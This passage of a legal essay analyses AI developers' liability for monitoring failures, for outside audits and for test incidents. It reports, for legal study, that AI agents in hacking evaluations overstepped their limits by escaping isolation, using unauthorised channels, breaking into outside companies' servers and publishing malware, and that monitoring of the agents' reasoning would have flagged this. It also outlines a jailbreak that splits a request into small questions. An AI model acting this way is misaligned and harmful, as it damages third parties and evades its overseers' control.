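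Reliance is also hard to prove. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the company's monitoring as a way to protect people and communities, and says the company notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". That is good evidence of an undertaking, but OpenAI published it in April, too late for anyone in Tumbler Ridge to have relied on it. A future victim might have a better claim, for instance if a father saw alarming messages on his son's screen and did not call the police because he believed OpenAI would.

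The allegation that executives overruled the investigators would help prove carelessness, but not increased risk or reliance. OpenAI's later change of criteria might also suggest that the old ones were too strict. If OpenAI made that change after the shooting, Rule 407 would bar the plaintiffs from using it to prove negligence. But O'Leary wrote on February 26 that the company had begun working with experts on the criteria "several months ago", so some of the changes may have come before the shooting. The jury could hear about those earlier changes, and the plaintiffs could ask why nobody had looked again at accounts the company had already banned.

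Lawyers have started to use this theory against OpenAI in other cases. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) lists negligent undertaking as a separate claim alongside strict products liability. The theory would be strongest if a developer made a promise to a particular person. Suppose it told a woman it had permanently banned her stalker, so she moved back home. If the developer carelessly restored his account and he used the chatbot to find her, she could prove both the undertaking and her reliance on it.

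### *Tarasoff* and the duty to protect

The plaintiffs can also argue that OpenAI had a duty to protect the victims even if it had not undertaken to do so. They rely on *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). Prosenjit Poddar, an outpatient at a University of California hospital, told his doctors that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. Deciding that he needed to be confined, they notified the campus police, who found him rational and let him go after he promised to stay away from her. He later killed her (Lior, *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*, 2026). The California Supreme Court held that a therapist who determines, or should determine, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must use reasonable care to protect the likely victim.

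The therapists owed this duty because of their special relationship with their patient, Poddar. The police officers had known of the danger and had detained him, but the court dismissed the claim against them because it held that they had no such relationship with either Poddar or Tarasoff. Knowing that someone is dangerous is therefore not enough to create the duty, which is a serious problem for the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs.

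In a brief filed on November 18, OpenAI argued that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist, according to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026). This is true, but courts also recognise special relationships outside medicine, such as those between schools and students. OpenAI's stronger point is that it has no professional tie to most of its hundreds of millions of users. But it could read Van Rootselaar's conversations and cut off her access, and people use ChatGPT to talk about their mental health. The order releasing the chat logs, quoted in CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations* (2026), identifies ChatGPT's responses to a self-described minor with mental health problems as a "central issue" in the cases.

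Lior favours a limited duty for AI companies. She points out that therapists must break a strict duty of confidentiality to warn anyone, while an AI company owes its users much less confidentiality. But she also sees serious difficulties, since even trained therapists struggle to predict violence and a company's reviewers may have less expertise. States also disagree about therapists' duty to warn. By Lior's count, 29 make it mandatory, 17 permit a warning without requiring one, and four recognise no duty.

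Tarasoff was also an identifiable victim. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a young offender had threatened to kill an unnamed child in his neighbourhood, and did so within a day of his release. The California Supreme Court held that the county had no duty to warn the neighbourhood, because he had not threatened an identifiable person. OpenAI says that none of the more than 10,000 messages it cites from Van Rootselaar mentioned the school. The plaintiffs could reply that they wanted OpenAI to alert the police, who did not need a victim's name to investigate.

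Another suit against OpenAI is closer to *Tarasoff* in this respect. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* describes a woman's claim that the company deactivated her stalker's account after flagging him for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity, but warned none of the people named in his chat logs. Lior discusses *Gavalas v. Google*, in which a father alleges that Google's systems flagged his son's account 38 times in five weeks but the company never restricted it. The son killed himself, so a court would have to extend the duty to cover people who are a danger to themselves.

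The plaintiffs would not need a special relationship if they could show that OpenAI helped create the danger. The California Supreme Court confirmed in *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021) that this requirement applies to defendants who merely failed to protect someone. If ChatGPT's answers made the attack easier, the ordinary duty of care would apply. The judge's redactions cover "tactical advice and operational guidance" on explosives and other weapons, so the logs may support this claim. But the plaintiffs would have to prove that these answers contributed to the shooting, and OpenAI says that Van Rootselaar's use had fallen from about 30 messages a day to about three in the months before it.

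An exemption for monitoring would leave the families with only that claim. They could no longer argue that OpenAI's own staff had recognised the danger months earlier and that a call to the police might have prevented eight deaths. Even with that argument, they would have to show that the police would have acted on the call and that doing so would have stopped her.

### The incentive not to monitor

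The incentive to stay ignorant can affect monitoring as well as testing. Lior warns that an overly broad duty could lead companies to stop monitoring, or to watch their users too closely and give governments access to private conversations.

The number of false alarms makes a broad duty especially unattractive. Suppose that 100 of a chatbot's 100 million users are planning serious violence. An automated monitor that detects 80 of them and wrongly flags one innocent user in 10,000 would produce about 10,080 alerts, fewer than 1% of them correct. If human reviewers then dismissed 95% of the false alarms and kept 72 of the real cases, 572 cases would remain, about one in eight of them real. A duty to report every alert would send police to thousands of innocent people. A duty to review alerts with reasonable care, and to report those that still look serious, would be much easier to defend.

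A developer could avoid even this narrower duty by having no monitor. But failing to look for a danger can be negligent, and Lior expects courts to reject wilful blindness when serious harm is already happening. Developers also monitor to keep business customers and protect their reputations. The incentive to avoid learning about dangers is therefore probably weaker for monitoring than for Wagner's chemical tests, though it could still affect how many reviewers a company employs and how much they write down.

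### *Prodigy* and Section 230

Congress has faced a version of this problem before. In October 1994 an anonymous user accused Stratton Oakmont, a brokerage firm, of fraud on a bulletin board run by Prodigy, an online service. In defamation law, a publisher such as a newspaper is liable for what it prints, while a distributor such as a bookshop is liable only if it knew or had reason to know that the material was defamatory. In 1991 a federal judge had treated a rival service, CompuServe, as a distributor because it did not review posts on its forums. Prodigy had content guidelines, software that screened for offensive words, and board leaders who could delete messages. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), a New York trial judge held that these efforts made Prodigy a publisher, which exposed it to more liability than a service that had made no effort.

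Congress responded in 1996 with Section 230(c). Paragraph (1) bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. Paragraph (2) protects a service that restricts access, in good faith, to material it considers objectionable. Congress wanted to encourage moderation but did not require it for protection under paragraph (1), so that paragraph protects a service that removes nothing as fully as one that moderates diligently.

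Courts have applied the first paragraph of Section 230(c) even to careless safety work. In *Barnes v. Yahoo!* (2009), Cecilia Barnes's former boyfriend had posted fake profiles of her with nude photographs, and strangers began to contact her. A Yahoo employee promised to help get the profiles removed, but Yahoo left them up for about two more months. The Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 barred her claim for negligent undertaking, because deciding whether to remove material is what publishers do. The court let her argue instead that Yahoo had broken a binding promise.

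Section 230 probably does not protect OpenAI from the Tumbler Ridge suits in the same way, because a chatbot's replies are arguably the developer's own information. In *Doe v. Internet Brands* (2016), the Ninth Circuit also allowed a claim that a modelling website had failed to warn its users about two rapists who found victims there. The court reasoned that a warning would not have required the site to remove anything. But that site had learned of the danger from an outside source, while OpenAI learned of Van Rootselaar by reading what she wrote.

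A law for AI monitoring modelled on paragraph (2) would protect a developer that banned or reported a user in good faith but was wrong. OpenAI could then have called the RCMP in June 2025 without worrying that Van Rootselaar might sue it. The law would not excuse the failure to call, because it would cover only the steps a company takes. But innocent users might receive a visit from the police and have no claim against the company. A legislature could reduce that risk by requiring a trained person to review each case first.

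A law modelled on paragraph (1), as the court read it in *Barnes*, would excuse far more. It would bar the claim even if reviewers never opened the alerts or executives suppressed a credible warning to protect the company's image. It would also give developers little reason to monitor well, since a company that monitored badly would be just as protected from liability.

A more precise answer to *Prodigy* would require a developer to respond reasonably when its staff identify a credible threat, but would not make it responsible for everything its users do just because it monitors them. This would remove most of the legal penalty for monitoring, but not all of it, because a company that never monitored its users would never identify a threat and so would avoid the duty to respond. The rule would therefore work best alongside a legal requirement to monitor.

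### Evaluators, auditors and certifiers

Outside evaluators can also face negligence claims over their protective work. In *Hempstead v. General Fire Extinguisher* (1967), a man hurt by an exploding fire extinguisher sued Underwriters' Laboratories, a testing organisation that had approved the extinguisher's design. A federal court in Delaware relied on section 324A to let the claim proceed, although the organisation had neither made nor sold the extinguisher.

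In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), Zayda Hanberry sued Hearst, the publisher of *Good Housekeeping*, after she slipped on her kitchen floor in shoes that carried the magazine's seal. She alleged that the shoes were dangerously slippery and that the magazine had not tested them properly. A California appeals court held that Hearst had to use ordinary care because it had lent its reputation to the shoes for its own profit. The court refused to impose strict liability, under which Hearst would have had to pay even if the design was sound and only her pair had a manufacturing flaw.

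Suppose an evaluator approves a chatbot without testing any long conversations, and the chatbot then endorses the delusions of the man who attacks his brother. If the developer would have delayed the release without the approval, the evaluator's carelessness increased the risk, and the developer also relied on its work. The brother could satisfy section 324A more easily than the Tumbler Ridge families could, because the approval helped put the chatbot on the market. *Hanberry* would help a customer who chose the chatbot because of a seal of approval more than it would help the brother, who bought nothing and probably never saw a seal.

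Many evaluators measure a model's abilities without approving it, and their liability would depend on what they agreed to do. In *Artiglio v. Corning* (1998), women with silicone breast implants sued Dow Chemical, which had studied the toxicity of silicones for the implants' maker. The California Supreme Court held that this general research was too remote from the implants to create a duty to the women. An evaluator that reported a model's score on a hacking test could similarly argue that it never undertook to look for delusions.

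Evaluators therefore have a reason to define their work narrowly. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding and withdraw it automatically when those assumptions no longer hold, because a change to a model can make an audit misleading within days or weeks. Customers would then know how far to rely on an audit. But an auditor worried about lawsuits could add so many conditions that its approval would mean very little.

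These questions may soon matter in practice. According to Reuters, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31 under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so a jury might have no settled standard for judging an early audit. An auditor that only checked whether a safety team existed would have undertaken much less than one that certified a model as safe to release.

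Auditors of company accounts have more protection, at least in California. In *Bily v. Arthur Young* (1992), the state's Supreme Court held that they generally owe a duty of care in negligence only to their clients, partly because the total losses of an audit's readers can be far out of proportion to the auditor's fault. That limit concerns financial losses and would not necessarily protect an AI auditor against a claim for physical injury.

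The threat of such claims could still leave developers with few auditors to choose from. An auditor that charged $500,000 for a review and faced a 1% chance of a $100 million judgment would expect to lose $1 million in court, twice its fee. It would have to raise its price, buy insurance or get the developer to agree to cover the auditor's losses. That agreement would put the cost on the company that profits from the model, but the auditor would then have less to lose from a careless review.

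A legislature could also limit auditors' liability. This would usually harm victims less than exempting a developer's own monitoring, because victims could still sue the developer, which has more money and decided to release the model. They would lose much more if the developer could also use the auditor's approval as a complete defence, since a careless audit would then leave them with nobody to sue.

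## When the testing itself causes harm

Testing can harm people directly, before a model has any customers, as well as indirectly, when an evaluator misses a danger and people then use the model. In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested for hacking ability left their test environment and broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets and had no part in the test.

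### The Hugging Face intrusion

The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company runs such tests to find out what its models can do and what safeguards they need for release. For this test, it left off some of the protections that customers' versions have and relied on isolating the models from the internet. An internal research model did most of the damage, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller role. On July 28, OpenAI (2026) said it had never intended to release the research model to the public.

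OpenAI had several warnings before the intrusion. The dates below come from the company's account, from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* and from *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026), an essay that criticises the company.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent (a model acting on its own) using an unauthorised message channel, and agents reaching the internet |
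| June 27 | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff decided not to stop the test |
| July 5 | After another alert, OpenAI opened a security incident and began repairs |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumed the tests |
| July 10–13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announced the intrusion |
| July 19–20 | A further alert led OpenAI to investigate and to connect its own models to the intrusion |
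| July 21 | OpenAI disclosed its role |

OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know the significance of what the other team had seen in May.

About 700 agents took part in the intrusion. They ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios. SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng* reports that they also reached five customer datasets. Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with the public models on its site (Paubox's *OpenAI says its AI agent drove Hugging Face breach*). During the same incident, the agents used other people's accounts on four other online services.

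Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and published the results on July 30 in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It reported that in six runs, or about one in 23,500, a Claude model had broken into the systems of a real organisation. The six runs affected three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, an outside company that provided the test environment.

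In the most serious case, Claude took credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of real data. In another, it published malicious software that ran on 15 outside systems. In the third, the model stopped when it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic had managed to contact two of the three organisations by the time it published its account, and neither had noticed anything.

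A week later Meta announced that one of its models had hacked another company during testing by Irregular. Meta also blamed a misconfiguration, according to an Associated Press story on SHOOTonline.

These incidents differ in ways that affect fault. OpenAI's models got around their isolation by exploiting previously unknown flaws, while the Claude models used a connection that should not have been open. Leaving the connection open looks like the simpler mistake, but a jury could find OpenAI's conduct more blameworthy because its staff continued after receiving warnings.

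### Could Hugging Face win in negligence?

Hugging Face would have good evidence that OpenAI was careless. OpenAI concedes that it should have responded sooner to some early signals. It also found that its system for monitoring models' written reasoning, which it had not been running on these tests, would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the intrusion. That finding may overstate how well the monitor would have worked at the time, because OpenAI had improved it using what it learned from the incident.

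OpenAI had a good reason to remove the safeguards that make a model refuse to hack, since a model that refuses cannot show what it can do. But this does not explain the lack of close monitoring, because a monitor can watch a test without changing the score. The company could reply that it checked the isolation beforehand and made repairs before resuming. A jury might well accept this as an excuse for what happened in May, but it would be harder to accept for the July 7 decision, which came after three warnings.

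Causation would be unusually easy to prove. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking the tests that OpenAI had restarted three days earlier, and the company has reconstructed what they did almost hour by hour. OpenAI could point to weaknesses in Hugging Face's own security, but in most states that would only reduce the damages.

The main obstacle to a negligence claim by Hugging Face is the kind of injury it suffered. Negligence law gives much less protection against financial loss than against injury to people or property, and Hugging Face mainly lost the confidentiality of its data and the time of the staff who dealt with the intrusion. In *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the California Supreme Court held that local businesses could not recover income they lost because of a gas leak that had not damaged their property. A court might treat a hijacked server as damaged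 property, but Hugging Face could not count on it. If the agents had instead disabled a hospital's equipment and a patient had died, OpenAI would clearly have owed the patient a duty of care.

Ramakrishnan argues that courts should close this gap by extending the duty of care to economic and emotional injuries when a model behaves much as a serious human wrongdoer would. Breaking into a company's servers is a crime when a person does it, so the duty would probably cover Hugging Face's losses. His proposed rule for malfunctions, described earlier, would also let Hugging Face take its case to a jury even if OpenAI had published nothing about the warnings.

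Products liability would be of little use against OpenAI, because it had not distributed the research model to anyone, and the copies of GPT-5.6 Sol under test were not for customers either. The doctrine better fits the supplier of some third-party software in the test environment, since that supplier had provided a flawed product. However, products liability generally excludes purely financial losses, so that claim would probably fail too.

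### Hacking laws and the "autonomous AI" defence

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers some losses that negligence law may not. A victim of hacking can sue under it for the cost of investigating and repairing an intrusion, if that cost is at least $5,000 in a year. But Hugging Face would have difficulty proving intent.

In *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), three lawyers argue that a claim is plausible under a provision against intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation and recklessly causing damage as a result. They think a company could be reckless if it disabled a capable model's safeguards, told it to exploit software flaws, and left it some connection to the outside world.

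This argument addresses the damage, for which that provision requires only recklessness, but the plaintiff still has to prove that the access was intentional. OpenAI intended its models to attack the targets in the test, but nothing published so far suggests that it intended them to attack Hugging Face.

The precedents Cohen and colleagues cite have the same limitation. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of a graduate student whose self-copying program spread across the early internet and did far more damage than he expected. He had not intended the damage, but he had intended the program to enter computers he had no permission to use. In *Bowen v. Porsche* (2021), a car owner alleged that a remote software update had caused damage, and Porsche had meant to send the update.

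Hugging Face would therefore need evidence that somebody at OpenAI knew the agents were entering other companies' systems and let them continue. The published warnings show only that staff knew about unauthorised activity inside OpenAI and about some internet access. Several agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised, but courts have not decided whether text generated by a company's model can count as the company's own knowledge or intent. OpenAI could also cite the Act's bar on suits for negligent software design. In June 2026, President Trump ordered the Attorney General to prioritise cases against people who use AI for hacking, which may lead to more prosecutions but cannot change what prosecutors have to prove.

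Since January 1, 2026, California's AB 316 has barred one defence in cases where a plaintiff claims that AI caused a harm. A defendant that developed, modified or used the AI may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). Defendants can still offer other defences and dispute whether the harm was foreseeable.

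Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, relied on AB 316 when it sued OpenAI on September 29. It alleges that the company broke California's computer crime law by "knowingly and without permission" accessing Hugging Face's systems or causing its agents to do so. AB 316 should stop OpenAI from arguing that its agents, rather than the company, did the hacking. But OpenAI can accept responsibility for what its agents did and still maintain that nobody there knew about it, so LASST has to prove knowledge in some other way.

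AB 316 changes even less in a negligence suit, because a company that carelessly loses control of a machine is already liable for the resulting injuries. The law may matter mostly for how lawyers present these cases to juries. Nguyen and colleagues complain that talk of "rogue" agents distracts from the managers who set up the tests and decided to continue them. In California, at least, a company cannot use such talk as a defence.

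### Investigations and lawsuits so far

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI to provide $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defence and to release the details of the attack (ITPro, *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*). Hugging Face later indicated that it would not take legal action, and in September the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to buy it (California Political Review, *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law*, 2026). A company in Hugging Face's position may have good commercial reasons not to sue a leading AI developer, so private lawsuits could be a weak deterrent even where the law allows them.

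LASST says that, as far as it knows, no AI agent has hacked it. It is asking for an injunction, not damages. To sue under California's unfair competition law, it must show that it lost money or property itself, and it cites the dozens of hours its staff spent briefing officials and the public about the incident. The argument is plausible, because the California Supreme Court held in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023) that diverting staff time to respond to a threat can be enough. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

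Public authorities have been more active. Fifteen state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records, according to *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack* (Stan, 2026). The Federal Trade Commission, a Senate subcommittee and several states began inquiries. Delaware served a subpoena, according to *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026).

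California sued OpenAI on November 16. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous. It accuses the company of unfair competition, including deceiving the public about its safeguards, and of creating a public nuisance, which is an unreasonable interference with rights the whole community shares. Smalley's *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (2026) reports that the state wants a court order changing OpenAI's practices, repayment of money people lost, and penalties of $2,500 for each violation. OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has found, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After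 the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). By early December there was no reported ruling in either the LASST case or California's.

California's claims avoid the main weakness in a negligence suit because the state does not have to prove that Hugging Face suffered the kind of injury that negligence law requires. An immunity that barred only claims for damages would therefore leave most of the state's suit in place.

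### What legal protection would have changed

A legislature that wanted to protect testing could have chosen an immunity, a rule that treats conduct before a sale differently from conduct after it, or an evidentiary privilege. The table shows how versions of these rules would have affected Hugging Face.

| Rule | Hugging Face's negligence claim | OpenAI's records of the warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Immunity for testing | Barred, however careless OpenAI was | Private, unless a regulator demanded them |
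| Liability only for gross negligence | Possible, based mainly on the decision to resume | Available through discovery |
| Strict liability only after sale | Unaffected | Available through discovery |
| No liability at all before sale | Barred | Private, unless a regulator demanded them |
| Evidentiary privilege | Allowed, but harder to prove | Mostly unavailable |

An immunity that covered evaluation but not training would also have led to a dispute over which one caused the harm. Hugging Face would have argued that the training did, and OpenAI that the evaluation did. The intrusion happened during an evaluation, but OpenAI reports that agents first communicated without permission and reached the internet during training runs in May and June. Some of that training rewarded models for getting around obstacles in unintended ways.

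The purpose of the test is debatable too. OpenAI says such tests help it choose safeguards for release, yet it never planned to release the model that caused most of the damage. The company could still learn about later models by testing that one. Researchers could also learn how well their latest training methods worked, which is closer to product development.

A rule that only delayed strict liability until the first sale would have made no difference, because American law already mostly works that way and leaves negligence liability in place. Exempting developers from all liability for what they do before sale would have gone further than an immunity for testing, because it would also have covered training runs.

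If an evidentiary privilege had applied, Hugging Face could still have used its own server logs to show what the agents did. But it could not have shown what OpenAI's staff knew on June 27 or why they resumed on July 7, both of which are central to a negligence claim. OpenAI has since published much of this information. Under a statute like the Patient Safety Act, however, permitted disclosures do not waive the privilege, so the underlying records could have stayed out of court even after OpenAI published a summary.

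Two of the organisations that Claude broke into learned of the intrusion only because Anthropic told them. If a privilege for test records had depended on keeping the findings secret, Anthropic's lawyers might have advised against telling them, and they would not have known that they had anything to sue over. Any such privilege should therefore require developers to notify people whose systems or data their models have reached.

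### Disclosure and consent

The best argument for some protection is that these companies told the public a great deal. Anthropic searched for incidents that nobody had complained about and encouraged other developers to do the same. OpenAI published a technical report, and two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigated independently. LASST then built much of its complaint from the resulting reports. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) conclude that state law arguably did not require OpenAI to disclose the incident. They expect companies that offer information to face more scrutiny than those that do not, as long as reporting stays voluntary.

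The tests are also valuable. Governments, hospitals and banks preparing for AI-driven cyberattacks need to know what the strongest models can do. Developers cannot find out by testing a model that refuses to attempt the task. If fear of lawsuits led them to run fewer or easier tests, the public might first learn about a new ability when a criminal used it.

Still, the companies made these disclosures without any special protection, which suggests that existing liability did not deter them. But California has since alleged that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but made only 27 of the incidents public, as SGGP reports, citing NBC News. The state also says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than published material and redacted messages. If that is true, the company may have become more guarded because it expected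 lawsuits. It may equally have wanted to avoid embarrassment, and a liability exemption would not have removed that motive.

Liability can also improve record-keeping. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to document every decision to reduce a model's safeguards, including who approved it and what containment they relied on, because such a record can defeat an accusation of recklessness. Meta's researchers said the company's lawyers had given them nearly the opposite advice.

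The first argument against protection is that it is unfair to victims. Hugging Face did not agree to take part in the test and received no payment for the risk. It could have learned whatever the public learned about the models' abilities without suffering an intrusion. An immunity would have made an uninvolved company pay for research that benefits everyone, and probably benefits OpenAI most.

Liability for an escape also discourages careless containment more than it discourages testing. Suppose a test has a 5% chance of causing $50 million of damage to outsiders, and $1 million of extra monitoring would cut that chance to 1%. The monitoring is worth buying because it prevents $2 million of expected damage. A company that has to pay for the damage will buy it, but a company with immunity that considers only its own costs will run the same test without it.

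The victims therefore have the stronger argument about immunity. The argument from candour is more persuasive for narrower protections, such as a limit on punitive damages for a company that promptly tells its victims what happened.

### A road test and a lead-paint study

People have died in tests of other technologies. On March 18, 2018, a self-driving car that Uber was testing hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the car detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber had disabled Volvo's built-in emergency braking so that it would not interfere with Uber's own system. The company relied on a safety driver to intervene, but she was looking at her phone. The Board mainly blamed the driver's inattention, but it also criticised Uber's safety procedures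 and its supervision of its drivers.

The Uber case is fairly similar to the OpenAI incident, because both companies switched off a protection for a test and relied on something else to keep outsiders safe. Uber settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter within two weeks, so no court decided how much care the company had owed Herzberg. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber but charged the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

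Negligence law applied to Uber even though its car was still being tested, and it is hard to see why it shouldn't have. Herzberg's family would have lost just as much if the car had been carrying a paying passenger. Anyone who proposes an immunity for AI testing should have to explain either how it would exclude a death like hers or why it should cover one.

Researchers can also owe special duties because of their research. In *Grimes v. Kennedy Krieger Institute* (2001), Maryland's highest court considered a study of lead paint in Baltimore. The study tested whether cheaper repairs could protect children from lead in old rental houses, where full removal was often too expensive. Families with young children lived in the houses, and researchers measured the lead in the children's blood to see how well the repairs worked. Two families sued, alleging that they had not been properly warned about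 the lead the institute had found. One mother said the institute took about nine months to tell her.

The trial judges ruled that the researchers owed the children no duty. The higher court disagreed and sent the cases back for trial. It held that a consent form can create a contract, and that the relationship between a researcher and a research subject will normally create a duty of care. The court did not treat the study's possible benefit to many other children as an excuse for endangering these ones.

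*Grimes* does not apply directly to Hugging Face, which had no relationship with OpenAI's researchers and signed no form. But it does not need one, because OpenAI's own models attacked it. The ruling would fit better if a developer gave half its users a weaker safeguard against delusions, without telling them, to measure how much the stronger one helped. Those users would be research subjects much as the children in Baltimore were, and the developer might owe them a warning as soon as it saw that the weaker safeguard was failing.

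### Strict liability for dangerous tests

Under negligence law, a victim of a careful developer gets no compensation. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, would change this by treating advanced AI like blasting with dynamite. Blasting is dangerous however careful the crew is, so courts make the blaster pay for any damage. Porcaro thinks the same is true of models that can hack, because their guardrails will always be imperfect. Judges and juries would no longer have to study the latest research to decide what a reasonable developer would have done, and the threat of large payments would encourage companies to develop better safeguards. He admits that courts have traditionally reserved this doctrine for risks of physical harm, which would be a problem for a victim of data theft.

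In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, Gabriel Weil is more concerned with disasters too large for any company to pay for. A developer that might cause $1 trillion of harm but has only $100 billion has too little reason to prevent that harm, even if it is certain to lose in court. Weil would therefore combine strict liability with punitive damages in smaller cases where the same kind of failure could have caused a catastrophe. The Hugging Face intrusion is close to the kind of case he has in mind.

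Suppose a testing programme has a 1% chance of causing a $10 million intrusion and one chance in a million of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected cost of the catastrophe is $1 million, but the company expects to pay only $100,000 of it, because it would run out of money. To make the company take the other $900,000 into account, a court would have to add $90 million to the damages for each intrusion.

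Nobody can measure a one-in-a-million risk of this kind. If the true chance were one in 100,000, the extra award should be $900 million. Courts could not easily award that much, because the U.S. Supreme Court held in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that punitive damages should rarely be more than nine times compensation.

Ramakrishnan replies that negligence takes better account of the benefits of risky work to other people. Under strict liability, a developer pays for all the harm it causes but earns only part of the benefit, so it may give up work that is good for society overall. He also thinks negligence can cover activities too dangerous to undertake at all.

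His point about benefits is more persuasive for released models that criminals misuse than for tests that go wrong. Blasting a railway tunnel also benefits the public, but courts still make the blaster pay for the neighbours' broken windows. Anthropic found six harmful runs among 141,006, so compensating the victims would probably have added little to the average cost of a test.

But the Hugging Face incident is a poor example of a danger that care cannot remove. Courts ask how far reasonable care would reduce the risk before they call an activity abnormally dangerous. OpenAI later found that running a model with ChatGPT's instructions and software could make it over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during this test. Those protections might also have made the test less informative, but close monitoring would not have. Porcaro's argument would be much stronger if a model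 escaped from a test that its developer had monitored well.

Strict liability would also make it more expensive for a developer to admit to an intrusion that the victim had not noticed, and two of the organisations that Claude entered had not noticed. A legislature that imposed strict liability for these tests would therefore have to require developers to notify victims, and set the penalty for concealment higher than the compensation a developer could expect to avoid.

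## Statutes that protect or reward safety work

A legislature can protect safety work by giving a company relief from liability for harm it causes while testing. An immunity covering OpenAI's intrusion into Hugging Face would be an example. A legislature can also reward safety work by giving a company that tests its model relief from liability when it sells the model and a customer's use of it injures someone.

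Most of the proposals to shield AI developers take the second approach. It is easier for courts to apply, because they only have to check that the company did what the statute requires. They don't have to decide whether a red-team exercise was mainly about safety or mainly about the launch date. But the protection then covers the sale of the product, which is the source of the company's revenue and of the harm that most current plaintiffs allege.

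To compare the proposals, suppose a man uses a released model to help him make a poison gas and seriously injures 150 commuters with it. The developer had trained the model to refuse such requests, but it complies if a user splits the request into many small questions. In one version, the company tested thoroughly, brought in outside chemists and still missed this flaw. In the other, its red team found the flaw and recommended a delay, but managers released the model on schedule.

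Under ordinary negligence law, the commuters would probably lose in the first version, because the company took reasonable care. They would probably win in the second, and a jury might add punitive damages. A legal shield therefore helps a careful company only by sparing it the cost and uncertainty of a trial. It helps a careless company much more, provided that company met the statute's conditions.

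### Protection for publishing information

The Illinois General Assembly's SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), would reward developers for publishing their safety plans. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations or at a computing cost above $100 million. It covers only "critical harms", meaning death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of property damage. The harm must involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model that, without meaningful human intervention, does something that would be a crime if a person did it.

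A developer would not be liable for such a harm if it met three conditions. It must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. It must have published a safety protocol and followed it until it released the model. At release, it must also have published a summary of its test results and what it did about the risks it found.

The protocol must describe the developer's tests, danger thresholds, safeguards, security and monitoring, but the bill sets no minimum standard for any of them. A developer could promise a week of light testing, carry it out and qualify. It could redact trade secrets, and no official would have to review the rest. It would not need to publish anything new for a model it reasonably expected to be no more dangerous than one it had already evaluated.

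A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by agreeing to follow the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, or by letting a federal agency evaluate its models, whether or not the agency approved them. Complying with another state's similar law would also count, so a developer that followed California's SB 53 might gain a protection in Illinois that it does not have in California.

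The threshold means that a developer could owe less after contributing to more injuries. If each injured commuter could recover $4 million, a developer that carelessly contributed to 99 injuries would owe $396 million. If it contributed to 100 and had met the conditions, it would owe nothing. After an attack, the company's lawyers would therefore want to prove a higher injury count, and the victims' lawyers a lower one.

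There is a serious argument for a special rule for disasters that no company could pay for. Ramakrishnan warns that a developer facing a ruinous judgment may "gamble for resurrection" by rushing into even riskier work, because it has little left to lose. A liability shield would remove that temptation, but it would also remove much of the reason to prevent the disaster. The shield would also begin at $1 billion, which the largest developers could pay.

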